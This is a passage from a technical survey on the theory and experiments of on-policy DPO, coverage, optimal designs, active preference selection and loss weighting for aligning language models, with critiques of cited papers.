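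4. By the definition of coverage, $h^\top V(\pi^*)\,h$ is at most $C_*(r_k)$ times $h^\top V(\pi_k)\,h$. This carries the limit over to the directions that matter for the optimal policy.

If $V(\pi^*)$ has a variance of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, the new parameters lie within $r_{k+1}$ of $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2=\xi\,C_*(r_k),\qquad \xi=\frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\beta^2 n}\,\ln\frac{9\beta Rn}{\delta}.$$

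The formula applies only if $r_{k+1}$ is at most $R$ and at most $1/(2\beta)$. The old radius enters the formula only through the coverage, because each round fits the policy afresh to the latest batch.

Coverage is never worse than $C_*(r)=e^{2r}$. The next table shows the recursion under this worst case, starting from a radius of 5, where the coefficient is about 22,000. The two values of $\xi$ are illustrative, and the larger one corresponds to batches about nine times smaller.

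| Round | Radius with $\xi=0.0001$ | Radius with $\xi=0.0009$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.031 |

With $\xi=0.0016$, the first bound is 5.9, which is larger than the starting radius, so progress is not guaranteed. Above the minimum batch size, the error shrinks at least geometrically until coverage is close to 1. The error then stays near $\sqrt\xi$, and only a larger batch can reduce it further.

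The recursion also helps address a gap in the theory of T-PILAF, whose proof replaces the current policy with the optimal one without justification. For log-linear policies, this substitution worsens the result by at most a factor equal to the coverage coefficient, which is close to 1 once the policy is near the optimum.

### Offline and on-policy label requirements

An offline learner gets all its pairs from the reference policy, so its coverage never improves. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for any such learner, whatever its training method. In one version of the hard case used in the proof, the reference policy gives nearly all its probability to one response, while the optimal policy is close to uniform over many. Nearly every pair then contains the same response twice, so there are too few informative labels to distinguish the possible optimal policies.

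In such a case, an offline learner needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to bring the parameter error below $\varepsilon$, where $C=C_*(R)$. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with on the order of $\max(C, R^2/\varepsilon^2)$ labels. This comparison assumes that $\beta R$ stays roughly constant and omits logarithms and factors that depend on the number of features.

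Here are illustrative numbers for $C=10{,}000$ and $R=10$, with all the omitted factors set to 1 and the rounds rounded up:

| Target error $\varepsilon$ | Offline labels | On-policy labels per batch | Rounds | On-policy total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 1 million | 7 | 7 million |

The offline learner needs fewer labels when a rough answer is enough, but at $\varepsilon=0.1$ on-policy sampling needs only a twentieth as many. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation because coverage is multiplied by $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the offline learner and by a logarithm for on-policy sampling. That description fits only while coverage determines the batch size. Below $\varepsilon=R/\sqrt C$, which is 0.1 here, the number of on-policy labels also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the advantage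 can't exceed a factor of $C/R^2$.

Batches of equal size also waste labels. To halve a radius of $r$, the batch size must be proportional to $C_*(r)/r^2$. With the worst-case coverage $e^{2r}$, the relative sizes for radii of 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31 and 0.16 are 881, 24, 8, 9, 19 and 56. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is bad, and late, when precision matters. If coverage grows fast enough with the radius, the total number of labels is about that of the first and last batches combined.

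Song and colleagues (2024) had already used coverage to compare offline and online training in *The Importance of Online Data*. They showed that offline DPO needs coverage of every policy it might learn, while online methods need it only for policies near the reference policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, then found that two stages of sampling can be enough without deliberate exploration. Their method needs on the order of $\max(D^2/\beta^2, 1/(\beta\varepsilon))$ labels, up to a factor for the complexity of the reward class. Here $\varepsilon$ is the lost policy value, and $D$ is a stricter coverage coefficient that accounts for every response the reference policy might give. Coverage again sets a minimum number of labels instead of multiplying the total.

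Poor initial coverage can still make learning inefficient. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), sampling greedily from the current estimate works because the KL penalty keeps the ratio between the optimal and reference probabilities bounded. But the bound is exponential in the reward range divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward range of 2 allows a ratio of about 485 million. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a related iterative method, for preferences that need not come from rewards, can also be exponentially inefficient if it relies on its own updates to explore.

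### The preferential G-optimal design

Kim and colleagues remove the initial coverage cost by mixing designed pairs into the on-policy ones. The designed pairs should reveal the reward gap between any two responses to any prompt, including responses that the current policy rarely gives. The standard tool for this is a G-optimal design, which minimises the largest prediction variance. But it has to respect the fact that comparisons reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt, so Kim and colleagues build a *preferential* version:

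1. Centre the features within each prompt by subtracting a mean $m_x$ from every $\phi(x,y)$. The mean is taken under the response design $q_x$ of the next step, so one has to solve for the two together.
2. For each prompt, choose the distribution $q_x$ over responses that minimises the largest value of $(\phi-m_x)^\top V_x^{-1}(\phi-m_x)$, where $V_x$ is the covariance of the features under $q_x$. The smallest achievable value is $d$.
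3. Compute a G-optimal design over all combinations of prompt and response, using the centred features. Keep only how often it uses each prompt, and discard its choice of responses.
4. To produce a designed pair, draw a prompt with these frequencies and two responses from $q_x$.

The value $d$ in step 2 comes from applying the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to the feature vectors with a constant 1 appended to each. The theorem gives $d+1$, and subtracting the constant's contribution of 1 leaves $d$. Step 3 discards the overall design's responses because that design might use only one extreme response for a prompt, leaving nothing to compare it with.

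For the combined design, the largest variance of a centred feature is at most $d^2$. Step 2 implies that $d\,V_x$ is at least as large as the outer product of any centred feature vector for that prompt. Averaging over prompts, $d$ times the combined covariance is at least as large as the matrix of the overall design in step 3. The overall design has a largest variance of $d$, so the combined design's is at most $d \cdot d = d^2$. When each prompt has only $m$ candidate responses, the same argument gives a bound of $(m-1)d$, which is smaller than $d^2$ when $m \le d$.

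Training then takes two rounds, each sampling from an equal mixture of the current policy and the design. In the first round, the samples from the design are enough to estimate all the reward gaps so well that the fitted policy's probabilities can't be too far below the optimal ones, which gives it good coverage. In the second round, the on-policy samples come from this fitted policy and provide precise information about the directions that matter.

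The guarantee is that $h^\top V(\pi^*)\,h\le\varepsilon^2$, which corresponds to a loss of about $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ in policy value. It requires batches on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ and a target $\varepsilon$ at most on the order of $1/d$. Neither the reference policy's coverage nor $\lambda$ appears in the guarantee. An earlier exploration method by Xiong and colleagues uses batches of similar size but needs about $d$ rounds and computes a new exploration policy in each.

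Kim and colleagues leave open whether a better distribution over prompts could reduce $d^2$ to order $d$. Choosing the two responses of a pair jointly, instead of drawing them independently, avoids the question. The ordinary Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem then applies directly to the feature differences and gives a design over pairs whose largest variance is exactly $d$. ODPO computes this kind of design. The proof of the two-round guarantee still works, because the ratio between the optimal and fitted probabilities of a response depends only on errors in its reward gaps to other responses.

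The paper suggests that a bound of order $d$ would also remove a factor of $d$ from the batch size. Its proof doesn't support this, because that factor comes from having $d$ parameters to estimate. The smaller bound would instead relax the condition on $\varepsilon$, which would lower the minimum batch from order $d^3R^2$ to order $d^2R^2$. For 128 features and $R=10$, with constants set to 1, the minimum would fall from 210 million labels to 1.6 million.

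### Obstacles on a real model

A log-linear policy has fixed, known features, but a network's features change during training. Freezing everything below the last layer, as several of the design methods do, would keep them fixed, but the policy might then be unable to reproduce the true rewards. Kim and colleagues say their results would then include an additional error term, which more rounds would not remove.

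The constants are also large. In the example with two responses, 10,000 labels were usually enough to improve coverage. The general formula, with $R=5$ and $\delta=5\%$, requires about 7 million labels to guarantee any improvement. Part of the excess comes from the factor $e^{4\beta R}$, which is 7 if reward gaps can reach 1, about 3,000 if they can reach 4, and about 9 million if they can reach 8. This factor reflects the low label variance of lopsided pairs, which on-policy sampling doesn't offset. The inverse-variance weight might replace this worst case with something closer to an average, but the theorem doesn't cover weighted sampling.

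The designed half of the mixture also needs a separate response design for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open how to avoid this. With a small pool of responses per prompt, each design is easy to compute, and one could compute 161,000 of them in advance. But the theory assumes that each design can include any possible response. The responses with the most extreme features are then probably gibberish, and annotators' judgements of gibberish may not follow any reward that is linear in the features.

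Restricting the design to responses that the reference policy generates avoids the gibberish but brings back the coverage problem. In the two-response example, a pool of eight responses would include the better one only 8% of the time. A design can specify a response with certain features, but a language model has no simple way to write one on demand. People or a stronger model could write such responses, but that would cost more.

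### Experiments on language models

Kim and colleagues did not test the designed mixture on language models. Their experiments compare on-policy with off-policy training, without any designed pairs.

The first experiment trains models to summarise Reddit posts. The paper describes the starting model as Pythia-1.4B, but its footnote links to a 1-billion-parameter version. A reward model based on Pythia-6.9B labelled two responses per prompt. On-policy DPO generated and labelled new responses in each of five rounds, while off-policy DPO trained for five epochs on the first round's data. Over five runs, on-policy training kept improving both the reward and the win rate, as judged by GPT-5-mini. Off-policy training levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

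The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, with the reward model ArmoRM as annotator. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Off-policy DPO, 3 epochs | 41.3% | 41.2% |
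| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

On-policy DPO improved with every round and ended about four points ahead on the length-controlled rate. Scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, stayed about the same or rose slightly under both methods.

These comparisons hold the amount of training roughly constant, but not the number of labels. On-policy DPO labelled new pairs in every round, so by the end it had used five times as many labels as the off-policy baseline for the summaries, and presumably three times as many for chat. The theory is about the number of labels, so testing it would require giving the offline learner an equally large set of labelled pairs from the reference policy. In the chat runs, the label counts were probably equal only at the end of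 the first on-policy round, and that one round did worse than three epochs of off-policy training. The results show that fresh responses are worth labelling when labels are cheap, but not how much coverage reduces the number of labels needed.

Sun et al. (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, find that on-policy data aren't always best for DPO. In experiments with five models, alignment benefited from diverse data in an early stage and from high-quality data in a later one. One would expect this pattern if a policy's own responses have poor coverage at first, and it gives some support to including designed or otherwise varied pairs in the early rounds.

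### Resetting the reference policy

Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in a reward model's scores instead of to preference labels. REBEL replaces the reference policy with the latest policy in every round. If each round is solved exactly, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, so it eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. In the chat experiment, REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version, which subtracts part of the implicit reward already learned, reached 44.1% in the fifth round. These differences are small and the chat results have no error bars, so they only mildly support the explanation.

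Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, recommend the same resetting. They study REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the expected reward, and measure coverage by how many responses one must draw to see an optimal one. They construct a case in which the starting policy needs at most six draws on average, but during training this number becomes exponentially large while the expected reward keeps rising. Each step raises the best response's score in proportion to its probability, so the score of a common, fairly good response can rise faster and take probability away from the best one. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak if the policy is to reach near-optimal reward. If the reference is reset often, the penalty can be strong in every round without stopping progress.

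The two recommendations differ because Huang and colleagues want the highest reward, so they can accept ending up with only the best responses, whereas Kim and colleagues want the policy that maximises $J$ for a fixed reference. The coverage collapse is also consistent with the improvement theorem. The theorem assumes that each round completely minimises the DPO loss, which is convex for log-linear policies, so training can't stall partway. This protection may be weaker for fully online T-PILAF, which takes one step per batch. To first order, its expected step follows the gradient of $J$, and Huang and colleagues' example of collapse includes gradient ascent on a KL-penalised objective of that form.

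## Active learning and exploration

Annotators can label only a small fraction of the response pairs a policy can generate, so *active learning* selects the pairs whose labels are expected to be most informative. *Exploration* makes the policy generate responses that it would otherwise rarely produce. For example, if a policy has generated eight responses to a prompt, active learning can be used to look for the most informative of the 28 possible pairs. Finding a good response when all eight are poor requires exploration.

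### Entropy, disagreement and gradients

An active learner scores candidates by how uncertain the model is about them. Active Preference Learning (APL), which Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts with the *predictive entropy* of each prompt. It samples $M$ responses and computes

$$H(x)\approx-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(y^{(m)}\mid x).$$

APL first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then labels whichever of their response pairs have the largest implicit reward gap. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes a successor, divAPO, that merges the two stages into one.

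Both stages are questionable. Entropy measures how varied the responses are, not how uncertain their rewards are. A request for a poem has high entropy even when the model predicts the annotator's preferences well. The sum of log-probabilities also grows in magnitude with response length, so the score favours prompts with long answers. The second stage picks the pairs whose labels the policy predicts most confidently. This can help early in training, when some confident predictions are wrong, but later most of these labels only confirm the policy's predictions.

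Disagreement among reward models comes closer to measuring ignorance. One trains several reward models on the same labels from different random starts and compares their predictions. Suppose five models all give the first response in one pair a 50% chance of winning, and for another pair they give 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so its entropy is one bit in each case. But a label for the first pair provides no information about which model is right, while a label for the second provides 0.4 bits on average. The drawbacks are that training several models takes more compute and that models with the same pretrained base may make the same mistakes.

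Gradients can provide a similar measure from a single model. If the parameters are off by a small vector $h$, the predicted reward gap is off by $g^\top h$. When $h$ has covariance $M^{-1}/n$, the variance of that error is $g^\top M^{-1}g/n$, which is the prediction variance that appears in G-optimality. The predicted gaps from a large group of models whose parameters varied in this way would have the same variance.

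### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, apply this idea to all the layers of a language model. They score a pair by

$$u=\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}}g\,g^\top,$$

where the small number $\lambda$ makes $V$ invertible. The matrix leaves out the label variance, like the simpler designs described earlier. In the experiments, each round goes as follows:

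1. Draw 1,000 prompts and have the current policy write three responses to each, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. Compute the gradient of the implicit reward for every response. Use only the parameters of a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to the network. Scale each gradient to length 1 and project it randomly to 8,192 dimensions.
3. Select the pair with the largest $u$, add its $g\,g^\top$ to $V$, and repeat until there are 50 pairs.
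4. Label the 50 pairs, train on them with the DPO loss for four epochs, and start the next round with new responses.

The update in step 3 keeps near-duplicates from filling the batch. With $\lambda=1$ and $g$ of length 1, $u^2$ is 1 for a pair in a new direction, 0.5 after one identical pair and 0.1 after nine. The updates within a batch don't require labels, so the method can choose all 50 pairs before the annotators start. Because 50 labels cover few of the 8,192 directions, the early rounds mostly select dissimilar pairs.

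The theory bounds the error in the estimated reward gap by a multiple of $u$ plus a small remainder. It assumes a very wide, fully connected network and an extra penalty in the loss. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the argument is unproven for transformers, the architecture of language models. Even where the bound holds, it identifies gap estimates that may be wrong, but it doesn't establish that choosing the largest $u$ takes fewer labels than choosing at random.

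Scaling the gradients also departs from the theory, and the paper's reasons for it are contradictory. According to one passage, raw gradients favour short responses, but according to another, they favour long ones. In the experiments, scaling helped on long-form questions and made little difference on summaries.

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarising Reddit posts and answering long-form questions. A reward model trained on human preferences labelled the response pairs and scored the final policies on 100 prompts per task. ActiveDPO reached higher average rewards than random selection, APL and APO, a method that assumes a linear reward. The paper plots the margins over random selection but doesn't give them as numbers. The comparison with APO is unequal because APO did not get new responses from the updated policy.

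The advantage over the other methods also varied. With Llama-2, APL did worse than random selection, and one ActiveDPO curve ended close to those of the other methods. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to differ less on larger models and on noisy data.

### Settling which response is better

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* starts from a different goal, which is to identify the better response in every candidate pair. A wide confidence interval for a reward gap is harmless here if it lies entirely above zero. A narrow interval that contains zero still leaves the winner undecided. The paper therefore divides the variance in G-optimality by the squared gap and looks for the design that minimises

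$$\rho(\mu)=\max_i\frac{g_i^\top M(\mu)^{-1}g_i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

The true gaps are unknown, so the main algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the rewards, computes a design for the undecided pairs, labels a batch and removes the pairs whose estimated gaps are clearly different from zero. A simpler greedy rule labels the pair with the largest *remaining uncertainty*, which is the half-width of its confidence interval minus the absolute value of its estimated gap.

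Suppose there are 100 features and each pair isolates one of them. Ninety-nine pairs have a gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on interval width spreads labels evenly and needs $100/0.1^2=10{,}000$ labels. The greedy rule needs $100+1/0.1^2=200$, because it stops labelling the easy pairs early.

This saving matters less for the policy, because the policy's value depends on the size of an error, not on whether the error reverses a ranking. The greedy rule uses half of its 200 labels on the near-tie. If errors in all 100 gaps matter equally, splitting the labels evenly would roughly halve the total squared error. The paper leaves open how the reward model's accuracy affects the aligned language model.

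The label bound depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, whereas most earlier bounds describe only the worst case. Its leading term is the smallest possible $\rho$, up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound for any method that is reliable on every such problem contains the same quantity multiplied by $8s'(B)$, where $B$ is the largest reward gap. This factor is 0.84 for $B=2$ and 0.14 for $B=4$.

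The other terms are much larger in practice. For 100 pairs, 15 features, gaps up to 1 and a 5% failure probability, the theoretical algorithm's warm-up phase alone needs about 6.5 million labels, while the version in the experiments used 75.

The main experiment used recorded human choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It trained a linear reward on frozen features from Gemma 2, in batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules. The learned rewards also picked better responses out of eight, as judged by two larger reward models, although some confidence intervals included zero. The paper shows the size of these gains in charts and doesn't state the accuracy margin over random selection separately. No experiment trained a policy on the selected pairs.

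### Choosing prompts before generating responses

In each round, ActiveDPO generates 3,000 responses, of which at most 100 appear in the 50 labelled pairs. When a reward model does the labelling, this generation can cost more than the labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, therefore choose prompts before generating responses to them. Their method, DOTA, works like this:

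1. Generate and label responses for 3% of the prompts. Use them to train an embedding model that places prompts close together if they lead to similar preference data.
2. Group all prompts into clusters, 125 for one dataset.
3. Pick a cluster, generate and label responses to some of its prompts, and update the cluster's score. Repeat until there are pairs for 30% of the prompts.
4. Train on these pairs, make the new policy the reference policy, and start again from step 3.

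A cluster's score is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ over its labelled pairs, plus a bonus for rarely visited clusters. The average is high when the policy assigns higher probability to the losing response than to the winning one. Computing this difference requires the label, so it can't be used to choose which of two unlabelled pairs to send to an annotator, only to predict where similar pairs might be found.

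Zhang and colleagues compared DOTA with random selection of 30% of the prompts and with training on all of them. The table lists the results for random selection, DOTA and all prompts, in that order, with compute in units of $10^{18}$ operations.

| Model | Average on objective benchmarks | Average on open-ended tasks | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.3 / 42.8 / 42.4 | 57.2 / 61.9 / 62.0 | 5.8 / 6.0 / 19.8 |
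| Qwen3-4B | 49.4 / 52.6 / 52.9 | 69.2 / 73.0 / 72.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 / 11.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.9 / 45.6 / 45.8 | 69.2 / 72.9 / 73.7 | 1.8 / 1.9 / 6.3 |

DOTA beats random selection by 2.7 to 3.5 points on the benchmarks and by 3.7 to 4.7 on the open-ended tasks, with at most 7% more compute. The paper's headline threefold saving is relative to training on all prompts, and random selection saves just as much. The scores are averages over three runs, but the table doesn't show how much the runs varied.

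The reason the method works is less clear. Zhang and colleagues argue that a larger log ratio implies a larger training gradient, but the gradient contains the derivative of the log ratio, whose length doesn't depend on the ratio's value. The score also sums log-probabilities over whole responses. If each token contributes −0.5 on average, a winning response with 300 tokens and a losing one with 200 give a score of 50 regardless of quality. DOTA may therefore favour prompts for which the reward model gives long answers higher rewards. That might explain some of the gain on open-ended tasks, though it is a less obvious explanation for the gain in mathematics.

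One ablation also seems to contain a mistake. The row for clustering without the adapted embedding model repeats the accuracy and compute of random selection for all three models, but the paper reports elsewhere that DOTA without the warm-up still beats random selection by 3 points on Llama's open-ended tasks.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested APL against random selection with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5, and the prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong reward model, both methods won 50–60% of comparisons with the starting policy, and the difference between the methods was not significant. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, APL did worse. A cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with APL.

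The method section describes a separate evaluation model, but the experiments lacked this safeguard because they measured win rates with the same judge that labelled the pairs. The study did check general ability on seven standard benchmarks. With the weak reward model, policies could win over 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

APL did help in one case, when Gemma-2B trained on the harmlessness prompts with a safety reward model. Benchmark accuracy changed by −9.6 ± 15.9 points under random selection and by +0.1 ± 0.4 under APL. The large spread under random selection means that some runs collapsed and others didn't. Avoiding an occasional collapse could be worth the extra computation, but the effect was much smaller with the stronger base models.

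The studies with favourable results used other selection rules and other measures of success:

| Study | Selection rule | Source of labels | Measure of success | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Gradient uncertainty, 50 of 3,000 pairs per round | Reward model | Scores from the same reward model | Higher, no figure stated |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Remaining uncertainty, batches of 50 pairs | Recorded human choices | Accuracy of a linear reward model | Higher, no figure stated |
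| Zhang and colleagues | Cluster scores, 30% of prompts | Reward model | Benchmarks and language-model judges | 2.7 to 4.7 points higher |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Entropy, then largest implicit gap | Several reward models and GPT-5 models | Win rates from the same judge, and benchmarks | No consistent gain |

The null result is therefore strong evidence only against APL, the one rule the study tested. Among the favourable studies, Lin and colleagues found APL worse than random selection on one model. Zhang and colleagues found that SeRA, which keeps the 30% of pairs with the largest implicit gaps, beat random selection by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the benchmarks while using about twice the compute. Selecting for large implicit gaps seems to be a poor rule. Gradient uncertainty might do better, but no comparable independent test of it seems to have appeared by October 2026.

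### Responses that never appear

None of these selection rules can use a response that the policy hasn't generated. Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of one in a million, and its reward is 1.5 higher than that of every alternative. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 77%. But 100,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy have an 82% chance of not including it.

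In a second hypothetical world, this response is worse than the alternatives by 1.5. Until the response appears in a comparison, the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so no method can use them to distinguish the two. Reweighting the observed pairs can't help, because none of them contains the response. A learner needs about 500,000 pairs on average to see it once. In general, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, which is about 180,000 here.

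Kim and colleagues cite two earlier proofs of such a lower bound and say it applies to any learner, online or offline, that starts from the reference policy. That wording is too broad, since a learner with a list of all possible responses could send the rare good response to an annotator. The bound applies when the learner can obtain responses only by sampling from policies that rarely produce the good one.

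PILAF has the same limit because its first round is ordinary sampling. If later training raised a response's probability from 1% to 2%, the upward tilt at $\beta=0.1$ would then raise it only to 2.1%. The tilt amplifies preferences the policy already has, so it does little to discover new ones.

### Optimism

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), or XPO, changes the loss to move the policy towards responses whose rewards are still uncertain. It follows the principle of *optimism*: when several reward hypotheses fit the labels about equally well, the learner acts on the one that predicts the highest policy value. If the prediction is correct, the policy improves, and if it is wrong, the next labels reveal the error.

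In DPO, the policy itself is the reward hypothesis, so the promised value is easy to calculate. If the rewards implied by $\pi_\theta$ were correct, $\pi_\theta$ would be optimal, and its advantage in policy value over the reference policy would be

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

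XPO therefore adds a small multiple of the average $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over reference responses to the DPO loss. Minimising this sum lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy often generates, unless the preference labels favour them. Comparisons between observed responses only determine the odds of those responses relative to each other, so the extra term can move probability to unseen responses without increasing the DPO loss.

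Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The paper calls this a one-line change to online DPO. The policy is guaranteed to become nearly optimal even if the reference policy has poor coverage, provided the policy class is not too hard to explore. The guarantee still holds with larger batches and fewer updates, or with additional pairs from the reference policy.

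*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), or VPO, applies the same principle to the reward model. It fits rewards by maximum likelihood but adds a bonus for the best policy's value under those rewards. If the rewards are shifted to average zero under the reference policy, the bonus is proportional to the KL divergence in the formula above. For offline data, VPO reverses the sign of the bonus, which makes the learner pessimistic about responses the data barely cover.

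VPO's guarantee is about *regret*, the total value lost during learning, and it matches the rates of standard reinforcement learning methods that estimate uncertainty explicitly. For those methods, regret over $T$ rounds typically grows as $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. The paper also reports that VPO outperformed the baselines on summarisation and on a set of science questions.

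Kim and colleagues object that exploration methods often require optimising complex, impractical objectives. The extra term in XPO is easy to compute, but the theory assumes training finds the policy that minimises the whole loss, which gradient descent on a network may not do. Most unseen responses are gibberish, so an optimistic method will also waste labels on them unless the network generalises from a few bad examples to the rest.

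The hybrid baseline in the PILAF experiments, which resembles XPO, did better than ordinary sampling in the iterative test and worse in the online one.

### Comparison with reweighted sampling

PILAF doesn't track which pairs annotators have already labelled, so it is as likely to draw the hundredth pair of one kind as the first. In the example above, ActiveDPO's $u^2$ for that hundredth pair would have fallen by a factor of 100. But selecting pairs by uncertainty changes their distribution, and ActiveDPO doesn't correct the loss for this, so its training steps lack the approximate alignment with the gradient of $J$ that the inverse-variance weight provides.

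A D-optimal design for a fixed pool can specify every comparison before labelling begins, whereas the methods in the table can specify at most one batch at a time because they depend on a model that changes during training.

| Method | What it must compute | Uncertainty estimate | Planning before labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILAF | Mixed logits from the policy and the reference policy | None | One batch |
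| APL | Several responses per prompt, with entropies and implicit gaps | Entropy of the responses, not of their rewards | One batch |
| Disagreement | Predictions from several reward models | Spread of the predictions | One batch, once the models have some labels |
| ActiveDPO | A gradient for every response, and the matrix $V$ | $V$, updated with every selected pair | One batch |
| Greedy rule for remaining uncertainty | A refitted reward and a confidence interval for every pair | The confidence intervals | One batch, after each refit |
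| DOTA | Clusters of prompts and an average score for each | A bonus for rarely visited clusters | Only until the next cluster update |
| XPO and VPO | One extra term in the loss | None; the term stands in for it | One batch of responses from the updated policy |

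## Weighting the training loss instead of choosing the data

After annotators label a set of pairs, a developer can still decide how much each pair counts in training. A loss weight has the same effect on the expected gradient as a sampling weight, but it also magnifies the noise in each label.

### The covariance of a weighted estimate

Suppose that some parameter setting $\theta^*$ reproduces the true reward gaps, and that each weight depends on the prompt and the responses but not on the label. The error of the weighted estimate is then roughly the noise in the weighted gradient divided by the curvature of the weighted loss:

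$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\;\approx\;H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(a_i-s(\Delta_i)\big)\,g_i .$$

Each term $a_i-s(\Delta_i)$ has mean zero and variance $s'(\Delta_i)$, so the covariance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac1n\,H^{-1}G\,H^{-1},\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[w\,s'(\Delta)\,g g^\top\big],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}\big[w^2 s'(\Delta)\,g g^\top\big].$$

(In this section, $G$ is this matrix, not the design matrix $\mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$.) With equal weights, $H$ and $G$ both equal the information matrix $M$, and the formula reduces to $M^{-1}/n$. No other weights give a smaller variance in any direction. This follows from stacking $wg$ on top of $g$ and averaging $s'$ times the outer product of the longer vector with itself, which gives a matrix with blocks $G$, $H$, $H$ and $M$. An average of outer products can't have negative eigenvalues, so $G\succeq HM^{-1}H$ and therefore $H^{-1}GH^{-1}\succeq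 M^{-1}$. Equal weights are thus asymptotically efficient when the preference model is correct, and reweighting labels already collected can't add information to them.

Weights can easily lose information, though. Suppose 100 labels all measure the same quantity equally well, and ten of them get a weight of 10 while the rest get a weight of 1. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same variance:

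$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{190^2}{1090}\approx 33.$$

Two thirds of the labelling budget has been wasted. A sampler with the same weights would have collected about 53 of the 100 labels on the favoured kind of pair, and all 100 would count fully.

In other cases, weights make no difference. In the earlier example with correctness and brevity, giving every correctness pair a weight of 10 leaves both standard errors unchanged, because each kind of pair informs only one parameter and its weight cancels. Moving labels from brevity pairs to correctness pairs changes both standard errors.

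Applying the inverse-variance weight to the loss also increases the number of labels needed. For the three responses with rewards 0, 2 and 4, with labels spread evenly over the three pairs, a loss weight of $1/s'(\Delta)$ requires 63% more labels than equal weights to reach the same expected policy value. Drawing pairs in proportion to $1/s'(\Delta)$ requires the same increase in this symmetric example. But a final fit with equal weights can recover the information lost by weighting the loss, whereas it can't recover the information lost by labeling uninformative pairs.

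### What a weight can change

The main use of weights is to correct for data that came from another policy. If a distribution $\mu$ supplied the pairs, the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)}$$

makes the expected gradient equal to that of pairs from the current policy. This is *importance weighting*. It can't supply responses that $\mu$ never produces, and its effective sample size collapses quickly as the policies move apart. If the logarithm of $w$ is normally distributed with variance $v$, the effective share of the sample is $e^{-v}$. Suppose the log-probability ratio for one response has a standard deviation of 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2. The variance for a pair is then 8, and 60,000 pairs count as about 20. The policies that PILAF trained ended with KL divergences of 15 or more from the reference policy.

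With enough data, this correction changes the final policy only if no policy in the class reproduces the true gaps. In that case, the weights can make the fit more accurate on responses the policy is likely to write.

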